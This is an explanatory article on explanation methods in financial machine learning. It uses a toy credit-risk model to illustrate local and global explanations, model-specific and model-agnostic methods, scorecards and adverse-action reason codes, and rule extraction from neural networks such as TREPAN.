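# Local and global, model-specific and model-agnostic explanations in financial machine learning

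## The two distinctions and a small credit model

In machine learning, an explanation method is a procedure that produces a statement about how a trained model arrives at its outputs. In finance, the model might estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default or that a card payment is fraudulent. Some models are short formulas that a credit officer can read. Others, such as neural networks and ensembles of several hundred decision trees, have too many parameters for anyone to follow, and researchers developed most explanation methods for these models. The Financial Stability Institute's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on how regulators can approach the problem, treats explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human.

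Researchers usually sort explanation methods by whether they explain one output or the whole model, and by whether they need the model's internals or only its outputs. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found only three distinctions common to them: these two, and the distinction between models that people can understand as built and explanations added after training.

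Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, suggest thinking of an explainer as a function and looking at its inputs, which makes both distinctions clearer. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) writes a local explainer as a map E that takes a model f and one input x and returns E(f, x), an explanation of f at x. Most explainers also need data, typically a sample from the population on which the lender uses the model. A global explainer takes the model and the data but no particular x. The local/global distinction therefore depends on whether the explainer takes a particular x to explain. The specific/agnostic distinction depends on whether the analyst can inspect the inside of f or can only query it.

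### The credit model

A very small model is enough to show how the methods differ. A lender knows two facts about each applicant. D equals 1 if the applicant has a high debt ratio (debt payments that are large relative to income) and 0 otherwise. M equals 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the last year and 0 otherwise. The model predicts the risk of default, in per cent, as

risk = 5 + 10D + 5M + 20DM

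Half of all applicants have a high debt ratio and one fifth have missed a payment. The two are independent in this example, though in a real loan book they would tend to occur together. The lender approves anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or less.

| Debt ratio | Missed payment | Share of applicants | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (D = 0) | No (M = 0) | 0.4 | 5% | Approve |
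| Low (D = 0) | Yes (M = 1) | 0.1 | 10% | Approve |
| High (D = 1) | No (M = 0) | 0.4 | 15% | Refuse |
| High (D = 1) | Yes (M = 1) | 0.1 | 40% | Refuse |

Weighting each risk by its share gives an average of 2 + 1 + 6 + 4 = 13%.

The example follows the applicant in the last row, who has a high debt ratio and a missed payment. The model puts the risk at 40%, and the lender refuses the loan. Of those 40 percentage points, 5 are the starting level for every applicant, 10 come from the debt ratio and 5 come from the missed payment. The model adds the remaining 20 only when an applicant has both. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is the reason for using this formula rather than a plain sum. The formula does not determine how to divide the 20 points between the two factors, and different explanation methods divide them differently.

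The table also shows that the risk and the decision need different explanations. The risk depends on both variables, but the decision depends only on the debt ratio, since the lender refuses everyone with D = 1 and approves everyone with D = 0. A missed payment is therefore a good part of the reason for a score of 40%, but it has no effect on the refusal. Readers of an explanation of a credit model first need to know whether it is about the risk or the decision.

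### Local, cohort and global

A local explanation explains why a model gave its output for one particular input, such as one loan applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population of inputs. For the refused applicant, a missed payment raises the predicted risk by 25 points, from 15% to 40%. For an applicant with low debt, it adds 5 points. Averaged over the whole population, half of which has high debt, it adds 15. All three numbers are correct, but a bank that told the refused applicant "a missed payment adds 15 points" would be using a global explanation for an individual case and understating the effect by 10 points.

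Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for describing explanation methods, place cohort explanations between local and global ones. A cohort explanation covers a subgroup of the data or a region of the model's input space, for example "Among applicants with high debt, a missed payment adds 25 points." Molnar (2025) points out in *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter, that analysts often get one by running a global method on part of the data. In the two-variable model, the high-debt cohort and the refused applicant have the same missed-payment effect. With fifty variables, the members of a cohort would differ in the other forty-nine, and the cohort figure would again be an average that might fit none of them.

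It makes sense to label a statement local or global by what it describes rather than by the data behind it, because the reader will rely on the conclusion. "This applicant's risk is 27 points above average" is a local statement, even though the analyst needs the whole population to work out the average of 13%. Global conclusions can also be drawn from local results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed giving users a view of an entire model by showing them a few well-chosen individual predictions with explanations, and many analysts average local results over a dataset to rank the variables.

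Global statements also depend on the population. Suppose the lender opens a branch where only one applicant in ten has high debt. The average effect of a missed payment there is 5 + 20 × 0.1 = 7 points instead of 15, even though the model is the same.

Some definitions treat locality as a range of validity instead. In *A comprehensive taxonomy*, Schwalbe and Finzel call an explanation local if it holds in the neighbourhood of one input or a group of inputs, and global if it holds across the complete input space. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) makes this precise by defining a local explanation at x as a simple model that approximates f well on a ball of radius r around x, meaning all inputs at distance r or less. A global explanation does so on the whole region where people intend to use it. If distance in the credit model is the number of variables on which two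 applicants differ, then a ball of radius 1 around the refused applicant contains three of the four types of applicant, all except those with low debt and no missed payment. A ball of radius 2 contains everybody. On this definition, a local explanation gradually becomes global as r grows, and it is incomplete unless r is stated.

How much a local explanation tells its recipient about the rest of the model is a harder question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how far an explanation narrows the set of functions that would have given the same prediction for the one input. If the model could be any differentiable function (one whose output changes smoothly), neither its gradient at the input nor a counterfactual (a changed input that would have reversed the decision) is informative in the paper's sense. Counterfactuals become informative once the recipient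 knows that the output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The paper also conjectures that only functions that are already simple can have useful local explanations at every point. This strong claim is unproven, but its direction seems right: what a local explanation reveals depends heavily on what its recipient may already assume about the model.

An applicant whom a bank has turned down usually wants a local explanation, one that covers only their own decision. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rejected credit card applicant and contrasts this applicant with developers and regulators, who examine how the model works in general to find bias or weak performance. A validator, who checks a bank's models before and during their use, has to judge how a model will treat future applicants, which no single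 refusal can show. The audience does not always determine the scope, though. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of language-model interpretability, notes that developers investigating an odd case may prefer a local explanation. The same is true of a supervisor following up one customer's complaint.

### Model-specific and model-agnostic

A model-agnostic method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It works by perturbation, in which the analyst changes input values and observes how the output changes. A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one kind of model, such as the splits of a decision tree or the weights of a neural network.

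Published definitions of model-specific and model-agnostic methods conflate two questions. *A comprehensive taxonomy* defines the distinction by whether the method has to see inside the model, while Speith describes it by whether the method works for all types of model or only some. The two usually agree, because a method that needs only outputs can run on any model that produces them.

Gradients are model-specific by access but have wide coverage. A gradient records how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. An analyst normally needs the model's parameters to compute it, but can do so for logistic regression, neural networks and every other differentiable model. The method fails on a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps. Sokol and Flach call methods like this "model-class-specific", meaning that they are designed for a family of models, such as linear or logical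 models. They keep "model-specific" for methods that apply to only one type, such as decision trees. Abusitta, Li and Fung (2024), in *Survey on Explainable AI*, use "model-semi-agnostic" for techniques that work on some models but not all.

There is also a separate middle position on access. Schwalbe and Finzel call a method hybrid if it uses some of a model's intermediate outputs without needing the full architecture. Their example is DeepRED, which extracts rules from a neural network by fitting decision trees between the outputs of its layers. DeepRED needs less access than a method that works through every weight, but it applies only to neural networks.

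Leaving one variable out and retraining the model is hard to classify for a different reason. Molnar lists this method as model-agnostic, and it works for any type of model. But the analyst needs the training data and the ability to retrain the model, so someone who can only query a finished model cannot use it. By the access definition, it is therefore not model-agnostic.

Whether access or coverage matters more depends on the bank. A lender that buys its credit score from a vendor may have no way to inspect the model, so the methods it can use depend on its access. A lender that builds its own models and replaces them every few years will care more about which models a method works on. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, based their case for model-agnostic methods largely on this second situation, because a developer can swap the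 underlying model and keep the same form of explanation, or compare two candidate models in the same terms. They conceded that some fields may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may then be unacceptable.

### One method for each combination

Combining the two distinctions gives a table with four cells. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, uses this arrangement in its chart of methods, and it also works for credit. One well-known method can illustrate each cell.

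| | Model-specific | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Impurity importance: adds up how well each variable's splits, over all the trees in a forest, separate defaulters from payers | Permutation importance: shuffles one variable's values among applicants and measures how much the model's error grows |
| **Local** | Attention weights: give the share that a neural network assigns to each part of one input when it combines the parts | LIME: fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one input |

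Some methods fit more than one cell. The medical chapter describes SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input variables, as both local and global, because analysts use it to explain both single predictions and a model's overall behaviour. Papers also classify attention differently. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability*, Ribeiro and colleagues counted attention-based networks among the interpretable models, alongside decision trees and sparse linear models, whereas *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* treats a picture of attention weights as a local explanation.

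### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

All four methods in the table are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has finished training. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own formula or rules serve as the explanation. This section uses the two-variable credit model because it is inherently interpretable, so readers can check any explanation of the refused applicant against the formula.

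Post-hoc methods work on interpretable models too. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of computing permutation importance for a decision tree. The chapter always classifies reading an interpretable model directly as model-specific, since a regression weight has no meaning outside a regression model.

Whether a model is simple enough to interpret depends partly on the reader's patience. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user worked through 29,050. A decision tree can be interpretable locally but not globally if it is too large to grasp as a whole but a clerk can still trace any single applicant's path through it. A model's settings can also determine whether it is interpretable. An ensemble of boosted trees is normally opaque, but if the developer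 limits every tree to one split, the result is close to a sum of separate curves, one per variable, that a person can read.

With a post-hoc explanation one has to ask how closely it reproduces what the model actually does. This property is called fidelity. For an interpretable model that serves as its own explanation it is perfect by construction. For a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, an analyst can measure it by comparing the two sets of outputs. Take this surrogate for the credit model:

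risk = −15 + 30D + 25M

The surrogate matches the model for the refused applicant, at 40%, and for the two types who differ from that applicant in one variable, at 10% and 15%. For applicants with low debt and no missed payment, who make up two fifths of the population, it gives an impossible risk of minus 15%, where the model gives 5%. The surrogate is therefore perfectly faithful within radius 1 of the refused applicant but fails just beyond it. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

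Sokol and Flach split fidelity into soundness and completeness. Soundness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and completeness is how far it generalises beyond the case that produced it. One way to measure completeness is the share of all instances to which the explanation applies. The surrogate scores 0.6 by that measure, which is the combined share of the three types it gets right.

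A related property is stability, which is how little an explanation changes when an analyst recomputes it or slightly changes the input or the settings. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) measures stability under input changes by finding the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among inputs close to the one under study. An explanation can be stable and wrong, so neither property can substitute for the other.

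### The reference group

Many local explanations are feature attributions, which assign each input variable a number representing its share of the model's output. These numbers usually add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the prediction for a reference group, which can be a population or a single baseline case. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that analysts should choose the reference group to suit the question they want to answer.

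The choice of comparison group changes how much of the refused applicant's 40% risk there is to explain. That risk is 27 percentage points above the average for all applicants (13%), 34 points above the average for approved applicants (6%), and 20 points above the average for everyone the lender refused (20%). The debt ratio can't account for any of the last gap, because everyone in the refused group also has a high debt ratio.

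The same thing happens with real data. In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a model on a public credit dataset with ten variables and explained its prediction for one customer who had defaulted, changing only the comparison group. When they compared the customer with all applicants, or with those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important variable. When they compared the customer with other defaulters, income mattered less than the number of payments more than 90 days late and the share of available credit in use, and the effect of that last variable changed sign. Woźnica and colleagues recommend the comparison with defaulters for a bank that wants to know why the model did not rate this customer as riskier. An applicant who asks why they were refused when others were not is asking for a comparison with the people the lender approved.

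## Scorecards and reason codes, from the 1950s

A credit scorecard is a table that assigns points to each fact a lender considers about an applicant. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. Fair, Isaac and Company, originally an operations research consultancy, brought credit scoring into financial services, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview*. The firm was founded in 1956 and is now called FICO. Developers built the early scorecards with various statistical techniques, and logistic regression later became the most common.

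### From a regression to a table of points

The developer first sorts the values of each variable into bins, such as ranges of the debt ratio, and computes a weight of evidence for each bin:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all good payers who fall in the bin / share of all defaulters who fall in the bin)

A value of 0 means the bin has the same risk as the whole population, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. In the small credit model from the previous section, applicants with a high debt ratio make up 46% of those who repay and 77% of those who default, so their weight of evidence is ln(0.46/0.77), or about −0.51. For applicants with a low debt ratio, it is 0.85. Some authors put the defaulters in the numerator, which reverses the signs.

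A logistic regression then predicts the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a constant plus the sum of each variable's weight of evidence times its coefficient. If two variables carry much the same information, the regression can shrink their coefficients so that the card does not count it twice.

The last step turns log odds into points. In an example from the documentation of Toad, a software library for building scorecards, 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 additional points double the odds. The score is then 487.12 + 28.85 × ln(odds), where 28.85 is 20/ln 2. Each bin gets a fixed number of points, and a clerk can work out a customer's score by hand, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes.

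Fitting a logistic regression with no interaction term to the credit model, and scaling it in this way, gives a very short card.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Every applicant | 502 |
| Low debt ratio | 41 |
| No missed payment | 34 |

The lender's limit of 10% risk corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and a pass mark of 551. The refused applicant, who has a high debt ratio and a missed payment, scores 502. The card puts this applicant's risk at 37%, compared with 40% in the original model. The missing interaction matters more for applicants with low debt and a missed payment. They score 543, a risk of 13% instead of 10%, so the lender would now refuse a tenth of the population that it used to approve. A developer could fix this by combining the two facts into one variable with four bins, but doing so for many pairs of variables would make the card very long.

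### Coefficients and contributions

The table of points is a global explanation that also yields a local one. For a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, subtracting the score of a reference case r from the applicant's score leaves one term per variable:

contribution of variable j = βⱼ × (xⱼ − rⱼ)

The coefficient βⱼ is global because it is the same for every applicant, while the contribution is local because it depends on this applicant's value. The contributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(r). If the reference is a group, rⱼ is the group's average.

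Variables can rank differently by coefficient than by contribution to one applicant's score. On the small card, a high debt ratio subtracts 41 points and a missed payment subtracts 34, so the debt ratio has the larger coefficient. But half of all applicants have a high debt ratio, while only a fifth have missed a payment. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant loses 41 × (1 − 0.5) = 20.5 points for debt and 34 × (1 − 0.2) = 27.2 points for the missed payment, so the missed payment accounts for more of the shortfall. An applicant who has never missed a payment gains 34 × 0.2 = 6.8 points over the average from the same coefficient.

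A scorecard gives a bin the same points whatever else is in the applicant's file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses the example of someone using 85% of their credit limit, who has the same weight of evidence with a clean fifteen-year record as with a two-year record and recent late payments. The paper's conditional weight of evidence measures how much one fact changes the log odds of default given the rest of the record. In the credit model, a missed payment has an ordinary weight of evidence of 0.80 (with defaulters in the numerator, the paper's convention). The conditional value is 0.98 for applicants with high debt, whose risk of default rises from 20% to 40% when the lender learns of the missed payment, and 0.55 for applicants with low debt, whose risk rises from 6% to 10%.

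Sudjianto and Burakov do not offer this measure as a reason for refusal. It describes what a fact reveals about default, whereas a reason for refusal must explain the gap between the applicant's score and those of people who passed.

### How United States law came to require reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added the other protected characteristics in 1976 (Federal Reserve, 1999). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the duty to give reasons to the same 1976 amendments. Legislators expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain refusals. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that applicants could improve their position or correct errors in their files.

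Regulation B puts the Act into practice. The Federal Reserve (1985) proposed a wider choice of sample forms for giving reasons and an official staff commentary on the regulation. *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the legislation that transferred responsibility for the rules to the bureau in July 2011.

Lenders usually meet the duty with reason codes, short standard phrases chosen from a list. The CFPB advises in its current commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls such notices "feature-highlighting explanations" because they name a few features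 and withhold the rest.

### Two ways to choose the reasons

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for selecting reason codes from a scorecard. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either one.

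Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, 15 for debt and 10 for credit history.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 34 | 14 |
| Debt | 15 | 22 | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| History | 10 | 24 | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 76 | 31 | 72 | 27 |

Credit history is the first reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but income is the first when the comparison is with those near the pass mark. The scorecard and the applicant are the same in both cases, and the lender may use either method. Each shortfall is the contribution formula with the sign reversed, since the points already include the coefficient.

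Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the pass mark, because an applicant wants to know what would have been enough. The example supports this choice. The average applicant has 24 points for history, but applicants just above the pass mark have only 18. They therefore also lack 6 of the 14 points that separate the rejected applicant from the average.

A lender that compares refused applicants with people near the pass mark still has considerable freedom in choosing those people. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records, fitted an ensemble of boosted trees and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant. Switching between these two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Replacing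 the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7%. In the starkest case, an applicant with a recent serious late payment was using 53% of the available credit. The random group also averaged 53%, so the late payment was the leading reason. The similar group all had late payments but averaged 27%, so credit use became the leading reason.

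### Additive models and sparse scores

Later interpretable models kept the sum and changed its parts. A generalised additive model replaces each variable's coefficient or set of bins with a curve:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The curves are global, and the local contribution of variable j is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the average height in the reference group. Some versions add terms for pairs of variables. With one such term, the model could reproduce the credit model exactly, including the interaction. The lender would then have to decide whether a penalty for high debt combined with a missed payment counts as one reason or two.

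Sparse scoring systems are scorecards with only a few variables. Methods such as SLIM (2016), RiskSLIM (2019) and FasterRisk (2022) learn their small whole-number points directly from data, instead of rounding the coefficients of a larger regression. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) still builds on the older method, a logistic regression with weights of evidence.

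*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, August 2026) starts with an already interpretable model and measures what it loses as it is made easier to read. The model is a single product, α · x₁^β₁ · … · xₘ^βₘ, which a logistic function turns into a probability. Taking the logarithm of the product gives a sum, in which the exponents act like a scorecard's coefficients.

They derived four simpler forms. The pruned equation keeps only the variables with the largest exponents. The directional rule also replaces each remaining exponent with +1 or −1. The scorecard splits each variable at its median (or midpoint, if it is binary) to make a yes/no condition worth one to five points. The tally just counts the conditions met. The table shows how well each form ranked cases, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly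 the share of defaults or frauds in the data.

| Data | Cases | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 395,492 | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud | 151,112 | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
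| Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely reduced predictive performance, even though it cut the loan equation from 42 variables to about six. Turning continuous values into yes/no conditions reduced it substantially. This is weak evidence against the scorecards lenders use, because a developer would normally choose several bins per variable and place them carefully. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cut points to isolate the effect of losing the continuous values. The loan model could also be used only to monitor borrowers, not to decide on applications, because several of the variables, such as total interest received and time since the last payment, exist only once a loan is running.

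On the credit card data, the directional rule was as accurate as the full equation but not fully faithful to it, because the two ranked customers somewhat differently. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.74. A lender could safely use such a rule as its model, but should not present it as an explanation of the original equation. Lumadjeng and colleagues also derived a way to predict the directional rule's agreement with the full equation from the exponents and the training data alone. The average error was 0.017 on three of the datasets, but 0.236 on account fraud, where many cases had tied scores.

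The scorecard form could also mislead readers about how much each condition mattered. In one account fraud equation, the number of users sharing an internet address had an exponent of 0.56 and the customer's sex had 0.01. Every condition had to be worth at least one point, so the shared address got 5 points and sex got 1. A reader would conclude that sex mattered a fifth as much as the shared address, when its exponent was about one fifty-sixth as large.

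Thirty-six people assessed the forms without seeing how accurate they were, and found all three simplified rules easier to understand than the pruned equation. The 14 with a background in finance or risk preferred the directional rule in 57% of assessments, while the 20 AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally in 72%. The directional rule appeared as a sentence like "predict default when these are high and those are low". A clerk can apply a scorecard exactly as printed, but nobody could work out a decision from this sentence, pleasant as it is to read, because the classifier multiplies the underlying values.

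### When the explanation is the model

Reading a scorecard counts as a model-specific explanation, but the label is not very informative here. Someone who can only submit applicants to the small card and read their scores will see 577 for a clean applicant, 543 for one with a missed payment and 536 for one with high debt. If they know the model is a sum, they can work out the whole card from these scores and the differences of 34 and 41 points, so access to the inside adds nothing.

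That proviso matters because the same three queries to the original credit model return risks of 5%, 10% and 15%. An analyst who assumed that the effects add up would predict 20% for the refused applicant, but the model gives 40%. The two methods in the commentary also assume an additive model. They compare "the average score for each of those factors", and a factor has its own score only if the model is additive. Both methods work for scorecards and generalised additive models, so "model-class-specific" describes them better. A lender that moves to boosted trees needs another way to divide the score, and many have turned to Shapley values.

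A scorecard with several hundred terms is a global explanation in the sense that it covers every applicant, but not in the sense that anyone can understand it as a whole, because nobody can take in several hundred lines at once. Reading the lines one at a time is risky when the variables are related. For example, one of the seven-variable loan rules in *How Simple Can It Get?* treats high income as a sign of default. High income seems unlikely to signal default by itself, so this presumably reflects what the other six variables already capture about the loan.

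In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A very long scorecard is inscrutable as a whole, though each line is simple. A short scorecard can be nonintuitive, and the CFPB allows for this. If a lender scored the age of an applicant's car and that was a reason for its decision, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car's age has to do with credit.

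A long scorecard can still provide local explanations, because a computer can sort several hundred contributions and print the largest four. The share of the shortfall they explain varies by applicant. If someone falls 60 points short through 120 differences of half a point each, the four printed reasons are accurate but account for only 2 of the 60 points.

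## Decision rules taken from neural networks, from the 1990s

Nobody can read a neural network line by line like a scorecard, because its units combine each input with the others before the network produces an output. Researchers looked for ways to translate trained networks into if-then rules instead. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that present such methods. The first method dates from 1988, and many followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, possibly along with interest in neural networks themselves, and has recovered in recent years.

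### Reading the units or querying the network

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed a taxonomy that later surveys largely adopted. A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. A pedagogical method ignores the units and derives rules that reproduce the network's outputs. An eclectic method examines the units but derives rules from inputs to outputs directly.

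The small credit model can serve as an example, because it is also a small network. Let one hidden unit compute h = max(0, D + M − 1), which is 1 if the applicant has both a high debt ratio and a missed payment, and 0 otherwise. The output unit then computes

risk = 5 + 10D + 5M + 20h

A decompositional analyst starts with the hidden unit and writes "if D and M, then h". The risk exceeds the lender's 10% limit when 10D + 5M + 20h is more than 5, which gives "if D, refuse" and "if h, refuse". Replacing h with its conditions turns the second rule into "if D and M, refuse", which "if D, refuse" already covers. The final rule is therefore "refuse if the debt ratio is high". A pedagogical analyst submits the four types of applicant, gets two approvals and two refusals, and arrives at the same rule. Only the decompositional analyst learns that the network has a unit for high debt combined with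 a missed payment.

This example suits decompositional extraction because the hidden unit is either on or off. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume discrete activations, but units in real networks often take intermediate values.

The two approaches are forerunners of model-specific and model-agnostic methods. Andrews and colleagues also used a separate dimension, portability, to describe how far a method depends on a particular kind of network or training. They thus distinguished access to a network's internals from the range of networks a method covers, which many later definitions do not do. El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken both dimensions to the modern distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods.

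The older literature also uses "local" and "global" in more than one sense. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, Craven (1996) called pedagogical methods global and the other two kinds local. A decompositional method was local because it worked on one unit at a time, even though the rules it produced described the whole network. *The truth is in there* (1997) already drew the modern distinction between explaining how a network reaches one specific decision and explaining "the totality of knowledge embedded therein".

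### TREPAN, a tree trained on the network's answers

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated rule extraction as an ordinary learning problem, with the network's predictions as the labels. Their algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree that imitates the network across its whole input space, so the tree is a global surrogate.

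1. TREPAN submits the training examples to the network and labels each one with the network's answer instead of the true outcome.
2. It chooses which leaf of the tree to split next by computing reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of applicants and is right about 90% of them scores 0.04. It takes priority over a leaf that receives 5% and is right about half, which scores 0.025.
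3. It generates extra cases that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf and asks the network to classify them. Ordinary tree learners run short of data near the bottom of a tree, but TREPAN can make as many cases as it needs. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 for each split.
4. It finds the single yes/no condition that best separates the network's classes, then tries to improve it by building an "m-of-n" condition, which holds if at least m of n listed conditions hold.
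5. It stops splitting a branch when further queries show that the network very probably gives the same answer to every case there. The user also sets a maximum size, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

TREPAN would split the credit model's decisions once, on the debt ratio. If the lender lowered its limit to 7%, the tree would refuse anyone with at least one of the two problems, and if the lender raised it to 20%, only those with both. The risk formula is the same in all three cases, so the extracted rule depends as much on the limit as on the model.

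TREPAN generates cases by drawing each variable separately from its distribution in the training data, so it can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Some of the tree's splits may therefore reflect how the network classifies applicants the lender will never see.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, none of them financial. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns decision trees from the true outcomes. Accuracy is how often predictions match the true outcomes on new cases, and fidelity is how often they match the network's predictions.

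| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were smaller than C4.5's and more accurate on every dataset. On the protein-coding data they had 10 splits on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree was a good classifier but a mediocre description of the network, because it matched the true labels more often than the network's predictions. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and the accuracy figures imply that the tree was right in about 40% of these.

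In an early financial application, *Understanding Time-Series Networks* applied TREPAN to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The resulting tree predicted as accurately as the network, but equal accuracy does not guarantee that the two make the same predictions. Two models that each predict the direction correctly on 60% of days could agree on as few as 20% of all days.

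TREPAN only queries the network, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that it could extract trees from other opaque models too. It was therefore model-agnostic in the modern sense.

### Rules from credit networks

Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, compared three methods on three real credit datasets. Neurorule, a decompositional method, prunes the network, groups the activations of the remaining hidden units into a few levels and builds rules from those levels. Trepan is pedagogical. Nefclass learns fuzzy rules, in which an applicant can meet a condition such as "income is high" to a degree. Baesens and colleagues concluded that extracted rules can help a credit manager explain why a network classified an applicant as good or bad.

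Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, printed the rules from one of these datasets, Bene1, which covers 3,123 applicants to a large Benelux lender. The data had 33 inputs, but the rules use only seven. They class an applicant as bad if the applicant has savings of €12.40 or less and also meets all the conditions in one of these rows:

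| Rule | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cash loan, term over 12 months, client for 3 years or less |
| 2 | Cash loan, term over 12 months, owns no property |
| 3 | Cash loan, income over €719, owns no property, client for 3 years or less |
| 4 | Loan for a second-hand car, income over €719, owns no property, client for 3 years or less |
| 5 | Works in economic sector C |

The list classifies all other applicants as good. Mues and colleagues report that the extracted rules were very accurate on separate test data. As a global explanation, the list is useful to a validator, who can see at once that a higher income counts against the applicant under rules 3 and 4 and ask why.

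The list is harder to use for explaining a single decision. Suppose someone outside sector C asks for a 24-month cash loan. The applicant has €10 in savings, an income of €900 and no property, and has been a client for two years. Rules 1, 2 and 3 all apply, and each is enough for refusal. If the lender reports only rule 2, the applicant may conclude that owning property would have helped, although rule 1 would still have led to a refusal. If the software prints the first rule that matches, the stated reason also depends on the order of the rules, even though that order does not affect the decision.

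Approved applicants have the opposite problem, because the reason for their approval is that none of the five rules applies to them. Mues and colleagues dealt with this by converting the rules into a decision table with 14 columns, where each applicant fits exactly one column. One column approves applicants who have low savings, work outside sector C, want a second-hand car and have been clients for more than three years, so a clerk needs only these four of the seven facts to approve them.

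Even this column has more conditions than the decision requires. None of the five rules can apply to a long-standing client outside sector C who wants a second-hand car, whatever their savings. The column includes savings only because the table tests them first. The path to a decision in a table or tree can therefore be longer than the shortest sufficient reason for it.

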